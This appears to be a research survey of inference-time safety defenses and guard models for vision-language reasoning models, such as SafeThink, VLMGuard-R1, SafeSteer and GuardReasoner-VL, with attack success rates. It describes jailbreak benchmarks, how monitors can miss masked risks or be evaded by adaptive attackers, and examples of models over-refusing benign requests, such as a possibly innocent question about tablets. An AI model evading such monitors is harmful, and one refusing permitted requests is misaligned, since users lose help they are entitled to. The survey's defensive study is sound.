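|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 86.90 | 42.27 | 3.56 | 60.45 |
| Hate speech | 63.15 | 65.46 | 7.42 | 66.79 |
| Malware | 43.18 | 54.54 | 75.70 | 80.18 |
| Physical harm | 63.20 | 59.03 | 72.22 | 62.75 |
| Fraud | 80.52 | 66.23 | 85.06 | 61.91 |
| Privacy | 70.51 | 54.68 | 77.70 | 69.70 |

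Qwen3-VL-Thinking did worse with IGSR in four of the six categories, and its score for illegal activity fell by more than half. Dong and colleagues attribute this to errors by the judge. They read 100 of the model's responses that the judge had counted as failures with IGSR, and 87 contained an explicit refusal. Of these, 66 also offered a safe alternative and 21 gave a warning or pointed to support. One response refused to explain password cracking and suggested ways to protect an account instead, but the judge marked it unsafe. The other 13 responses varied, and some appeared to comply with the request.

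If the same share of failures in the illegal-activity category were really refusals, IGSR's score there would be about 92% instead of 42%, so the judge's errors could explain the whole drop. But Dong and colleagues didn't check the undefended model's failures this way. Some of those may also have been refusals, so correcting only IGSR's score would make the comparison unfair. They also don't say which tests the 100 responses came from.

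The paper's check of its judge doesn't settle whether GPT-4o misread Qwen3-VL-Thinking's refusals. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same scores as GPT-4o on HADES, but for three models other than Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The explanation also doesn't account for InternVL2.5, which isn't a reasoning model but did worse with IGSR in three categories.

The judge probably misread many refusals, but that doesn't show that IGSR protected Qwen3-VL-Thinking against this attack. Such errors would also make the model's other scores less trustworthy, including those that seem to show ECSO and AdaShield backfiring. Before relying on IGSR, an operator using this model should compare hand-checked responses with and without it.

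### VLMGuard-R1: adding advice to the request

A helper can also turn its reading of the situation into advice for the target model. Chen, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMGuard-R1*, introduced such a method in April 2025. Their helper, a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, reads the image and the request and produces a new request, T′, for the target model:

T′ = R(I, T)

y = π(I, T′)

In the published examples, R keeps the user's words and adds an advisory. In one, a user asks whether flushing will get rid of the animal shown in a toilet. The advisory includes a warning that flushing could harm the animal and a recommendation to explain how to remove it safely. The target model then gives those instructions. A plain refusal would have been less useful and no safer for the animal.

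To create the training data, a larger model compared a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. It then looked for the cause of the unsafe answer in the text, the image or their combination, and wrote the advisory from this analysis. The helper trained on roughly 10,000 such examples.

Chen and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, none trained to write a reasoning trace. GPT-4o scored safety from 0 to 10, and the table gives averages over the five models. The fixed instruction tells the model to check for harmful text in the image.

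| Defense | Safety, SIUO | Safety, MM-SafetyBench combined images | Helpfulness, SIUO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 5.64 | 59.6 |
| ECSO | 4.59 | 6.29 | 60.1 |
| MLLM-Protector | 4.65 | 5.49 | 56.0 |
| Fixed instruction | 5.04 | 7.37 | 57.7 |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 6.53 | 8.58 | 58.9 |

On masked risk, ECSO and MLLM-Protector made no real difference, and the fixed instruction helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues tested ETA only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it raised the SIUO score from 3.80 to 4.12, compared with 6.77 for VLMGuard-R1. VLMGuard-R1's lead over the next-best defense in the table was larger on SIUO (1.49 points) than on the combined images (1.21 points).

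Even with the improvement, the average score of 6.53 falls just short of 7, where answers start to show clear awareness of the risk on the judge's scale. A score of 5 or 6 means that the answer has no obvious problem but doesn't show this awareness. Helpfulness on SIUO varied by model, rising from 44.85% to 58.43% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but falling from 63.03% to 50.60% for InternVL2.5-78B.

On a separate set of harmless questions, no model lost more than two points. But when Chen and colleagues left the 977 harmless examples out of the training data, InternVL2.5-38B's score on harmless questions fell from 93 to 73, because the helper had learned to identify danger too often.

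No published test compares VLMGuard-R1 with IGSR, but they differ in which model decides whether to answer. VLMGuard-R1's helper often instructs the target model not to answer, so a wrong judgment by the helper can directly cause a needless refusal. IGSR gives the target model both readings and lets it decide, so the target can correct the helper but can also ignore it.

### When the intent is unclear

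All these methods can misjudge people. In one worked example in SIA's prompt, a user asks what is written on the signs held by people on the left of a picture of a rally. The sample reasoning describes the question as an attempt to infer their politics or incite criticism of them, although the user may be unable to read the signs. A model that copies this reasoning could become suspicious of many ordinary questions.

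IGSR can make the same kind of mistake. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a user shows white tablets in blister packs and asks for creative uses for them. GPT-4o acknowledges that the picture is ambiguous and the intent might be benign, then refuses because the user might be asking about drug misuse. Dong and colleagues present this as a success, but a parent looking for a craft project would get the same refusal, when a warning about handling medicines would have been enough.

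*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) criticizes SIA and similar methods for treating the inferred intent as reliable. A picture and a single question often don't contain enough information to tell what someone wants, and a better helper wouldn't fix that.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) instead proposes that the model ask users about their intent. Its training dialogues pair an ambiguous request with a neutral clarifying question and two possible user replies. For example, if the user says they will use only one of two cleaning products, the model helps. If they say they plan to combine the products for stronger cleaning, it refuses and explains the hazard. A malicious user can lie, so the question is a weak defense against deliberate misuse. It works much better for people who don't know their plan is dangerous.

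## Can unsafe reasoning be corrected while it is being written?

A safeguard can often correct unsafe reasoning while the model is still writing it, at least on small open models from 2024 and 2025. In February 2026, Ghosal and colleagues presented SafeThink, which checks each step of the reasoning trace and inserts a short reminder when a step looks dangerous. On JailbreakV-28K, it cut the average attack success rate across six reasoning models from 44.01% to 5.30%, with almost no loss of accuracy on visual mathematics. The tests don't cover masked risk or attackers who know about the defense.

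Fang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely recover from an unsafe trace without help. Most of the safeguards covered so far act before the reasoning starts or after the model has finished a draft, so they don't correct the trace while the model is writing it.

### How SafeThink works

SafeThink uses the guard model Llama Guard 3 as a monitor. It converts the guard's output into a score from −1 to 1, where higher is safer, and sets the passing threshold at 0.

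1. The target model proposes the next step of its trace.
2. The monitor scores the trace so far, including the new step.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the step stays and the model goes on to the next one.
4. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" to the trace, and has the model write three new candidates. The model continues from one that passes.
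5. When the trace is complete, the model writes its answer as usual.

Suppose a user photographs bleach and limescale remover and asks how to combine them into a stronger cleaner. In its first reasoning step, the model identifies the products, and the step passes the safety check. In the second, it starts to work out the proportions, and the step scores −0.6 and is discarded. After the reminder, the model may write a new second step warning that the mixture releases a toxic gas, and the later steps then build on that warning.

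If no step fails, the trace is unchanged, whereas a safety system prompt is added to every request, including harmless ones.

### A pass mark instead of a maximum

Ghosal and colleagues express the goal as a constraint on the model's next step. With x for the image and question, z₁ to zₜ₋₁ for the steps already written, z for a possible next step, π for the model, R for the monitor's score and τ for the pass mark, it is

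Pr[R(x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁, z) ≥ τ] ≥ ρ, where z is drawn from π(· | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

The constraint requires that at least a share ρ of the steps the model might write next pass. Once enough of them do, higher scores make no difference to the constraint. This is called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

To test whether higher scores were worth pursuing, the team had one model, VLAA-Thinker, write 20 responses to each of 500 JailbreakV-28K prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored the responses, and GPT-4 judged whether they were safe. The share of safe responses rose steeply as scores approached 0, then leveled off at around 90%, so pushing scores further above 0 would gain little. GPT-4 still judged about one in ten responses above the pass mark unsafe, which suggests that the monitor misses some unsafe responses.

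Raising the pass mark from 0 to 0.3 improved safety only slightly, but it lowered accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1. At the stricter setting, the monitor was interrupting harmless reasoning.

### Choosing the phrase

A good phrase makes safe steps likely without disturbing the model's reasoning more than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues measure the disturbance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, P and Q:

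D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

P is the distribution over the model's possible next steps with the phrase, and Q is the distribution without it. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical and grows when P gives a high probability to steps that are unlikely under Q. Among the phrases that satisfy the constraint, the rule selects the one with the smallest divergence.

The exact share of safe next steps is unknown, so the method estimates it by drawing k candidates after each phrase and counting how many pass. Suppose the model has only two possible next steps, a harmful plan and a warning. Without a phrase, it writes the plan 90% of the time. The table compares three hypothetical phrases, with k = 3 and ρ = 0.5.

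| Phrase | Chance of a warning | Candidates that pass | Estimated safe share | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| B | 60% | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| C | 90% | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

Phrase A barely changes the model's behavior but fails the constraint. Phrases B and C both satisfy it, and B is the better choice because it changes the model's behavior less. Three candidates give only a rough estimate, and phrase A would pass this test by luck about 10% of the time, so it is better to average the comparison over many traces.

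The published algorithm compares the estimated share with τ instead of ρ. This looks like a mistake, because every phrase would qualify with τ at 0.

SafeThink ran this search once, in advance, rather than for each request. It gave examples of unsafe reasoning to GPT-4, asked for corrections of one to five tokens, and tested the suggestions. "Wait, think again" left the scores below the pass mark, as did a longer phrase about rethinking step by step. Phrases that included the word "safely" raised the scores above the pass mark. SafeThink uses "Wait, think safely" for every model and request because it had the highest safety score and a low divergence.

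Adding only the word "Wait" has helped models correct mistakes in mathematics, but to correct unsafe reasoning they seem to need a hint about what to look for.

### Why drawing more samples failed

A simpler method would be to leave out the phrase, draw many candidates for the next step and keep the safest. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on HADES with R1-Onevision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. The best of 20 candidates still scored below the pass mark, while two candidates were enough to clear it when the phrase was included.

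Sampling can only find safe steps that the model is reasonably likely to write. If each candidate passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a jailbreak has reduced p, the chance that a sampled step is safe, to 1%, 20 candidates give only an 18% chance of finding a safe step. If the phrase raises p to 60%, three candidates give a 94% chance. ETA's sentence selection also depended on sampling a safe candidate, and a cautious opening helped by making safe candidates more likely.

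The team concludes that reasoning training leaves a model able to behave safely but makes it unlikely to do so under attack. The experiment supports this, because three words restored the safe behavior without any change to the weights. The result is weaker evidence that the model had already recognized the harm, since the word "safely" may have prompted it to check for harm.

### Why the first few steps matter

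Ghosal and colleagues also limited the corrections to the first m steps of the trace and varied m. They tested LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on HADES and OpenVLThinker on FigStep. In all three cases, the attack success rate fell sharply by m = 3, often by m = 2, and allowing later corrections lowered it little further.

Their explanation is that the early steps determine how the model interprets the request and plans its answer, and every later step depends on that text. If the model starts by treating the request as a technical problem, it goes on to work out the solution, but if it starts by treating the request as dangerous, it goes on to explain why it won't help.

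Part of the effect may simply come from refusal, since a model that has refused has little left to reason about and few later steps can go wrong. In the published examples, a refusal usually follows soon after the reminder.

The team bounds the total divergence from the model's normal reasoning by the sum of the divergences at the corrected steps, so making few corrections also keeps the disturbance small. If the monitor wrongly flags one step in the reasoning about a harmless request, the model still writes the remaining steps itself, although they now follow a safety reminder.

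One reminder is not always enough. In an example from HADES, the model kept exploring a malicious computing request after the first reminder, treating the image as a metaphor for the task. It refused only after the second reminder.

These results don't justify switching off the monitor after three steps. In the three test sets, the request already contains the harmful aim, so the reasoning tends to go wrong early. A request that looks innocent could lead to a trace that turns harmful much later.

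### Comparison with other defenses

Ghosal and colleagues compared SafeThink with four other ways to make a reasoning model safer without retraining it. ZeroThink forces the model to leave its trace empty. LessThink makes the model begin by briefly stating that it can answer without much thought. ZS-SafePath starts every trace with the words "Let's think about safety first". The fourth method is the static version of AdaShield.

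The six models were R1-Onevision, OpenVLThinker, VLAA-Thinker, Vision-R1, LlamaV-o1 and LLaVA-CoT. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table shows the average attack success rate on two of the four benchmarks and the average accuracy on MathVista, as percentages. The HADES column and AdaShield's JailbreakV-28K figure are averages calculated here from the paper's per-model rates.

| Defense | JailbreakV-28K | HADES | MathVista accuracy |
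|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01 | 53.34 | 63.51 |
| ZeroThink | 31.09 | 47.34 | 54.41 |
| LessThink | 31.78 | 41.19 | 52.98 |
| ZS-SafePath | 31.75 | 34.22 | 60.86 |
| AdaShield, static | 27.63 | 23.68 | – |
| SafeThink | 5.30 | 4.41 | 63.46 |

SafeThink had the lowest attack success rate for every model on all four benchmarks. On FigStep, it cut OpenVLThinker's rate from 49.2% to 4.4%. On MM-SafetyBench, Vision-R1's rate fell from 59.64% to 2.84% and LLaVA-CoT's from 58.14% to 7.91%.

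These low rates are more impressive because an attack counts as successful if any one of three responses is harmful. If failures were independent, a 5.30% attack success rate under that rule would correspond to about 1.8% for a single response.

Cutting the reasoning short improved safety surprisingly little. On HADES, an empty trace lowered R1-Onevision's rate only from 69.07% to 62.04%, still far above its base model's. Harmful text in the trace therefore explains little of the safety that R1-Onevision lost in reasoning training. However, the model rarely saw empty traces in training, so forcing one may itself make its answers less safe.

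AdaShield was the strongest of the four alternatives on average and lowered the rate for all six models on both tests in the table. The reduction varied a lot, from 61.96% to 21.87% for Vision-R1 on HADES but only from 63.33% to 52.79% for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K. AdaShield sometimes backfired in Dong and colleagues' comparison, although they may not have run the original method.

A model can also answer a harmful request despite a fixed safety opening. In one MM-SafetyBench example, the model continued from ZS-SafePath's opening by noting that drug trafficking is a serious crime, then answered the request anyway. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in text-only reasoning models. SafeThink inserted its reminder after the model had described the image, and the model refused.

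This comparison doesn't show that timing makes the difference, because SafeThink also deletes the dangerous step and draws several replacements, and ZS-SafePath does neither. A fairer test of timing would give both methods the same phrase and the same number of candidates.

The attacks that still worked against SafeThink varied by model. On JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision remained most vulnerable to ready-made jailbreak templates, which succeeded about 15% of the time, averaged across four types of image. Those templates worked less often against LLaVA-CoT, but about 12% of attacks that used logical arguments still succeeded. On HADES, attacks involving violence succeeded most often against R1-Onevision, at rates of 12% to 15%, down from 90% or more.

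### Effects on harmless requests

With SafeThink, the models' average accuracy on MathVista stayed within 0.05 points of their undefended average, and each request took less than a second longer. ZeroThink lowered average accuracy by about 9 points and LessThink by about 11. LessThink lowered Vision-R1's accuracy by 17.6 points, removing much of what reasoning training was meant to add.

MathVista is a poor test of over-refusal, because questions about charts and geometry seldom look dangerous. The monitor would probably flag more harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as how to store medicines away from children, but Ghosal and colleagues report no results on these. A false alarm does less damage than it would in a system that blocks requests, because the model can consider the reminder and still help. However, some models may refuse because of the reminder, and the tests don't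 show how often.

### Gaps in the evidence

The team chose the phrase using held-out examples from the same four benchmarks as the test items, which therefore covered the same kinds of attack. They also set the pass mark and the number of candidates from results on JailbreakV-28K and HADES. The results probably don't depend much on this overlap, because a general three-word phrase is less likely to overfit a benchmark than a long instruction refined on examples of each attack. A test on an unfamiliar kind of attack would settle whether they do.

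The method works with more than one monitor. With Qwen3Guard in place of Llama Guard 3, OpenVLThinker's rate on JailbreakV-28K was 0.88% and LlamaV-o1's was 4.82%. On HADES, all six models stayed below 7%.

Both Qwen3Guard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 read only text, so they can detect a danger in the photograph only after the trace mentions it. With masked risk, the trace may never mention it, since Xiao and colleagues found that models often omit the dangerous detail. If the trace describes the people near a cliff edge but not the cliff, it contains nothing for the monitor to flag. None of the four benchmarks focuses on masked risk, so how well SafeThink protects against it is unknown.

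Neither the paper nor its appendix reports tests against attackers who know about the defense. Such an attacker could try to avoid triggering the monitor or to make the target model ignore the reminder. The low rates were measured against jailbreaks that predate SafeThink, so a determined attacker may do better.

As with ETA, the operator must be able to insert text into the model's output and have the model continue from there, which not every rented model allows. Any safeguard that reads the reasoning trace, including a guard model trained on such traces, works only if the trace is visible and informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on how oversight could degrade.

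### Changing the model's internal activations

Activation steering adds or subtracts a vector inside the model while it generates its response, as in Wei and colleagues' defense. It doesn't need a readable reasoning trace, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, compare the model's internal vectors for a request with and without a safety opening such as "As an AI assistant". The difference points roughly toward caution but also contains noise. To reduce the noise, they collect such differences from many requests in advance and find the few main directions along which they vary. For each new request, SafeSteer strengthens the part of the difference that lies along those directions and weakens the rest. A small trained classifier estimates the probability p that the request is harmful, which sets the strength of the push:

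α = α₀ × (2p − 1)

With α₀ = 1, SafeSteer pushes the answer toward caution by 0.8 for a request with p = 0.9, and away from it by the same amount for one with p = 0.1. If the classifier wrongly labels a masked-risk request as harmless, SafeSteer could therefore make the answer less safe.

Across eight kinds of input, SafeSteer cut the average attack success rate from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 28.1 to 29.8. Adding only the safety opening to every request cut LLaVA's attack success rate to 21.2%, nearly three-quarters of the total improvement, but also cut its MM-Vet score to 9.2. The classifier restored most of the lost score by applying the opening only to suspicious requests. None of the models tested was a reasoning model.

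Steering might disrupt a jailbreak because of the size of the change it makes, regardless of direction. Yin, Bodin and colleagues tested this in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) by comparing steering vectors with random vectors of equal size, at three layers in each of five models. Subtracting the average shift caused by a harmless image restored more refusals than the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases, or 11 after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%, while the random vector left the rate unchanged. They didn't test SafeSteer or any reasoning model.

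The direction therefore matters, but the practical benefit is less certain. Those figures count refusal phrases at the start of the response. When a separate language model judged the responses, it classed 81% to 95% of the undefended ones as refusals, and the average gain fell from 41 points to 8. No method was best on every model, and a direction calibrated on one model didn't work on another. In a direct comparison using the phrase-based measure, telling the model to ignore the image raised the refusal rate by an average of 26.7 points, compared with 21.9 for the image-shift direction.

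Yin and colleagues found that steering caused almost no loss of ordinary ability, with a drop of at most 2.6 points on the English version of MMBench. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, found much larger losses when they tested four steering defenses on four models, with average MMBench scores falling by 21% to 32%. They were promoting a competing method that retrains the model, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The two teams used different implementations, and Yin and colleagues scaled each steering adjustment to the size of the shift an image normally causes, which may have kept the side effects small.

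## How do guard models that reason work, and how well do they screen?

A guard model that reasons writes an analysis of the content as well as a verdict of safe or unsafe. On standard tests, these guards catch far more harmful images than older guards. Most of that improvement seems to come from better training data, with the reasoning adding only a point or two. A good test score also doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reasoning guard caught 92.5% of ordinary harmful requests with images but only 37.1% of disguised harmful requests.

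Unlike activation steering, a guard model needs no access to the target model's internals, so an operator can put one around a rented model.

### A label or an explanation

A label-only guard reads the content and predicts a verdict directly, while a reasoning guard writes an analysis first, much as a reasoning model writes a trace before its answer. Given the request to combine bleach and limescale remover, a reasoning guard can write down what the two products are and why mixing them is dangerous before it labels the picture and question "unsafe".

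A human reviewer can also check the analysis when a user disputes a block. But as in any reasoning trace, an early mistake can lead to a wrong verdict.

### How GuardReasoner-VL learned to reason

In *GuardReasoner-VL* (May 2025), Liu, Zhai and colleagues introduced a reasoning guard for text and images. They built versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5-VL. The guard gives separate verdicts on the request and the response.

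The training set has about 123,000 examples from public safety datasets. Roughly half are text, a tenth are images alone, and the rest combine the two. GPT-4o generated about five reasoning steps per example.

GPT-4o already had the correct labels when it wrote this reasoning, and was told to reach the same conclusion without mentioning that it knew the answer. This keeps the reasoning consistent with the labels, but it teaches the guard to write a plausible case for a verdict, which is not quite the same as working one out. An operator should therefore treat the guard's analysis as a useful summary, not as proof of why it flagged something.

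Training had four steps:

1. The model learned to imitate the reasoning and labels in all 123,000 examples.
2. The trained model labeled the whole set four times, and the team kept only the examples it got wrong every time.
3. The team merged some pairs of these hard examples, joining their texts and combining their images. A merged example counts as harmful if either half is harmful, so the guard has to find harm hidden among harmless material. Merged examples made up a fifth of the 12,000 used in the last step.
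4. In reinforcement learning, the guard wrote 16 outputs for each example, and training made the better-scoring outputs more likely.

Keeping only the examples that the model always got wrong can also keep mislabeled ones. If a dataset has the wrong label for an image, a good guard will give an answer that doesn't match it four times out of four, and the last step will then push the guard toward the wrong label.

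The last step also limits how far one update can change the model, and the limit tightens as training goes on. For update s out of N, it is

limit = 0.2 × (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − s/N)

In a run of 100 updates, the limit would fall from about 0.2 to 0.02 by update 20, so the guard would explore mostly early in training.

### A reward for thinking longer

The reward in the last step depends on both accuracy and length:

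r = (r_safety − 1) / min(length, β)²

Here r_safety gives half a point for each correct verdict, or 0 if the output has the wrong format. The length of the reasoning is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and β caps how much of it counts.

If both verdicts are right, r is 0 at any length. Otherwise r is negative, and the penalty shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, up to the cap. The penalty therefore favors longer reasoning on cases the guard gets wrong.

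Suppose the guard gets one verdict right, so r_safety is 0.5, and its reasoning has length 0.5. The reward is −0.5 / 0.5² = −2 when β = 1, and −0.5 / (1/6)² = −18 when β = 1/6.

Although the second penalty is much larger, each penalty's effect depends on how much it changes with length, because training compares each output only with the other 15 for the same example and rescales the differences. With β = 1, doubling the length from half the maximum to the maximum cuts the penalty from 2 to 0.5. With β = 1/6, the penalty is 18 at both lengths, because it stops falling once the output reaches a sixth of the maximum. Liu, Zhai and colleagues used β = 1 for the main model and β = 1/6 for an "Eco" version, which writes less and scores about a point lower at the 7B size.

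The uncapped reward can favor a less accurate output. An output with both verdicts wrong and the longest possible reasoning gets −1, while the half-right output of length 0.5 gets −2. With β = 1/6, the same two outputs get −36 and −18, so the half-right one correctly scores higher. Under either setting, the reward does not measure whether the reasoning is true.

### How well it scored

Liu, Zhai and colleagues compared GuardReasoner-VL with other guards on 14 test sets, weighting the averages by the size of each set. The table gives F1 scores in percent. Prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the ordinary model instructed to act as a guard, and GuardReasoner-8B is a text-only guard.

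| Guard | Text requests | Images alone | Text with images | All requests | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 35.28 | 44.39 | 63.00 | 44.20 | 25.69 |
| Azure Content Safety API | 54.30 | 26.42 | 43.64 | 44.95 | 42.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 67.24 | 0.48 | 54.86 | 48.03 | 54.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 58.04 | 43.88 | 66.02 | 56.53 | 61.58 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.77 | 57.24 |
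| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 79.88 | 70.84 | 85.60 | 79.07 | 77.58 |

The paper reports an average lead of 19.27 points over the runner-up, prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GuardReasoner-VL was trained from that same model, so the lead mainly measures the effect of the extra training. The text-only guards rank low overall because they can't read images and scored zero on every test that included them. On text, one of these guards, GuardReasoner-8B, did slightly better than GuardReasoner-VL-7B.

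The image tests also favor GuardReasoner-VL. The images-alone test is a held-out fifth of the collections that supplied its training images, and the text-with-images test comes from SPA-VL, which also supplied training examples. The score of 70.84 on images alone is therefore not very impressive, and the guard could do worse on unfamiliar pictures.

Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024 to screen conversations about images. It does much worse on images alone. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the guard on three sets of images without text, and it labeled every image safe. Its F1 score was therefore 0, but 64.2% of its labels were correct because most of the images were harmless.

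The two commercial services also did poorly on images. Some of this may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since the image test includes hateful and political memes that a service might classify differently. The services are products for outside developers, so these scores are weak evidence about any further screening OpenAI and Microsoft run on their own chatbots.

### How much does the reasoning add?

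Liu, Zhai and colleagues also trained versions of their guard on the same examples with the reasoning removed. The versions trained with reasoning scored higher on both requests and responses, at both model sizes.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues measured this effect in December 2025 with OmniGuard, which screens text, images, video and audio. They trained it on more than 210,000 examples, with explanations written by larger models that were given the correct labels. They compared it with its base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, without this training, and with a version trained on labels only. The figures are average F1 scores in percent.

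| Content | Base model | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

On images, the labels account for more than nine-tenths of the improvement. The explanations may contribute even less than this suggests, because the paper's main results table lists the 7B model at 74.9 on images instead of 75.2.

It is also unclear whether OmniGuard reasons before it gives a verdict. The paper lists its output as a verdict, then the type of violation, then the explanation. If the guard writes them in that order, the explanation can't affect the verdict, and the whole gain must come from training on the explanations.

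Explanations seem to help more when the content is unfamiliar or complex. Zhu, Wen and colleagues found that on two tests that pair text with video or audio, the label-only version was less accurate than the base model, while the version with explanations was more accurate.

A model with no guard training can gain much more than a trained guard from writing an analysis before giving its label. *GuardTrace-VL* reports a small test in which Qwen2.5-VL-32B labeled 150 examples and was scored against experts' labels. Its F1 score was 70.48% when it gave only a label and 82.76% when it wrote a structured analysis first. Precision rose from 60.66% to 87.80%, while recall fell from 84.09% to 78.26%, so with the analysis the model raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more harmful examples. The gain for trained guards may be so small because training on labels already teaches them much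 of what they would otherwise work out in writing.

### GuardTrace-VL: checking the trace as well

Most guards check only the request and the response, so they can miss harmful content in the reasoning trace. GuardTrace-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard from November 2025, reads the image, question, trace and answer together, then writes a short analysis and a verdict. Unlike the monitor in SafeThink, it checks the trace after the target model has finished writing.

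The team built the training data from harmful text requests, many of which it turned into requests with images. Some got an unrelated picture, some got a matching one, and some became typographic attacks. Three open reasoning models responded to the requests, and three other vision-language models labeled each exchange as safe, harmful or potentially harmful. "Potentially harmful" covers responses that show willingness to help with something harmful but give no concrete steps, and seemingly harmless advice that someone could misuse.

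The team sorted the resulting 9,862 training examples by how far the three labelers agreed:

1. The guard first learned from 4,625 examples with unanimous labels.
2. On 4,950 examples with a two-to-one split, it learned to prefer the majority's analysis to the dissenting one.
3. Human experts settled 287 examples on which all three labelers disagreed. The guard trained on these together with 726 examples from the second stage that it still got wrong.

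The second and third stages use a method called direct preference optimization. With c for the correct analysis, w for the wrong one, p for the guard's current probabilities and p₀ for its probabilities before the stage began, training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ), where Δ = ln[p(c) / p₀(c)] − ln[p(w) / p₀(w)]

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the preference counts. If training doubles the probability of the correct analysis and halves that of the wrong one, Δ rises from 0 to about 1.39 and the loss falls.

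The first stage raised the average F1 score from 47.74% to about 90.7%, and the other two stages brought it to 93.10%.

The test set has 2,000 examples, all checked by experts. Llama Guard 4, Meta's 2025 guard for text and images, scored 79.55%, and GuardReasoner-VL-7B scored 74.32%. The closest score to GuardTrace-VL's was 88.86%, from GPT-5, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard. On the half of the test drawn from sources outside the training set, GuardTrace-VL still scored above 91%.

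The gap between GuardTrace-VL and Llama Guard 4 partly reflects different definitions of harm. The test counts potentially harmful exchanges as harmful, a definition that GuardTrace-VL learned in training and the older guards didn't. These exchanges make up 283 of the 1,079 positive examples, so a guard that caught every clearly harmful exchange but passed all the potentially harmful ones would score only 84.9%, even with no false alarms.

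The team also tested whether a guard needs the image by giving three text-only guards a caption instead. The best of these, ReasoningShield, was trained on text reasoning traces. On the subset built from jailbreak images, it scored 88.85%, compared with 92.39% for GuardTrace-VL.

*GuardTrace-VL* presents this as evidence that captions can't replace direct access to the image, but the gap is only 3.5 points and the two guards had different training data. On the same subset, the captioned text guard beat GPT-5 (87.55%), Llama Guard 4 (81.05%) and GuardReasoner-VL-7B (75.96%), all of which had the image. Training on traces seems to matter more for judging them than access to the image, perhaps because a trace often already describes the image. When the trace leaves out the dangerous detail, as it can with masked risk, a guard without the image depends entirely on the caption.

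### GuardReasoner-Omni

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this line of guards to video and audio in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. They trained on 181,000 examples and changed two parts of the earlier training method.

The reinforcement learning set includes only examples that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This excludes the examples it always got wrong, many of which may be mislabeled.

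They also reversed the incentive on length. With L for the number of tokens in the output, an output with both verdicts right earns

reward = 1 − 0.4 × tanh(max(0, L − 250) / 250)

Because tanh rises from 0 toward 1, a correct output earns 1 at up to 250 tokens, about 0.70 at 500 tokens, and more than 0.6 at any length. An output with only one verdict right earns 0.5 at any length, so a shorter output can't make up for a wrong verdict. Compared with supervised training alone, training with this reward shortened the 7B guard's outputs by more than a third and slightly raised its scores.

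On requests with images, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B had an average F1 score of 92.42%, compared with 76.13% for GuardReasoner-VL-7B and 38.76% for Llama Guard 4. Most of its lead over GuardReasoner-VL comes from two large test sets, SPA-VL and HoliSafe, which make up three-quarters of the test data. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 99.63% on SPA-VL, against 77.41% for GuardReasoner-VL, but some of its training data also came from SPA-VL. HoliSafe is better evidence because it was not used for training, and GuardReasoner-Omni scored 92.58% on it, against 74.40% for GuardReasoner-VL.

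The remaining three sets contain only images, and all three also supplied training data. The new guard averaged about 78.2% on them, weighted by set size, compared with 75.6% for the older guard. This improvement is much smaller than the one for images paired with questions.

Scores for the same guard can also differ a lot between papers. On UnsafeBench, a set of real and AI-generated images, Zhu, Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 18.29% for Llama Guard 4, while Bai and colleagues report 48.52%. For GuardReasoner-VL, they report 76.03% and 84.17%, respectively. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0 in OmniGuard's tests and 43.23% in SingGuard's. The teams probably used different prompts or versions of the data. A lead of a few points in one paper's table is therefore not a good reason to choose a guard.

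### Rules that change

Most guards learn one fixed set of rules, but different operators need different rules. A hospital may want its assistant to discuss drug doses that a homework app should block. SingGuard, which a team at Ant Group released in June 2026, takes its rules as part of the input. An operator can therefore add or edit a rule in plain language without retraining the guard.

The guard's training data includes the same content under different rules. The team narrowed a rule, widened it or added an exception, then relabeled the content, so the guard couldn't succeed by memorizing which content is harmful. In its written reasoning, the guard checks the rules one at a time and marks each as violated, not violated or not applicable.

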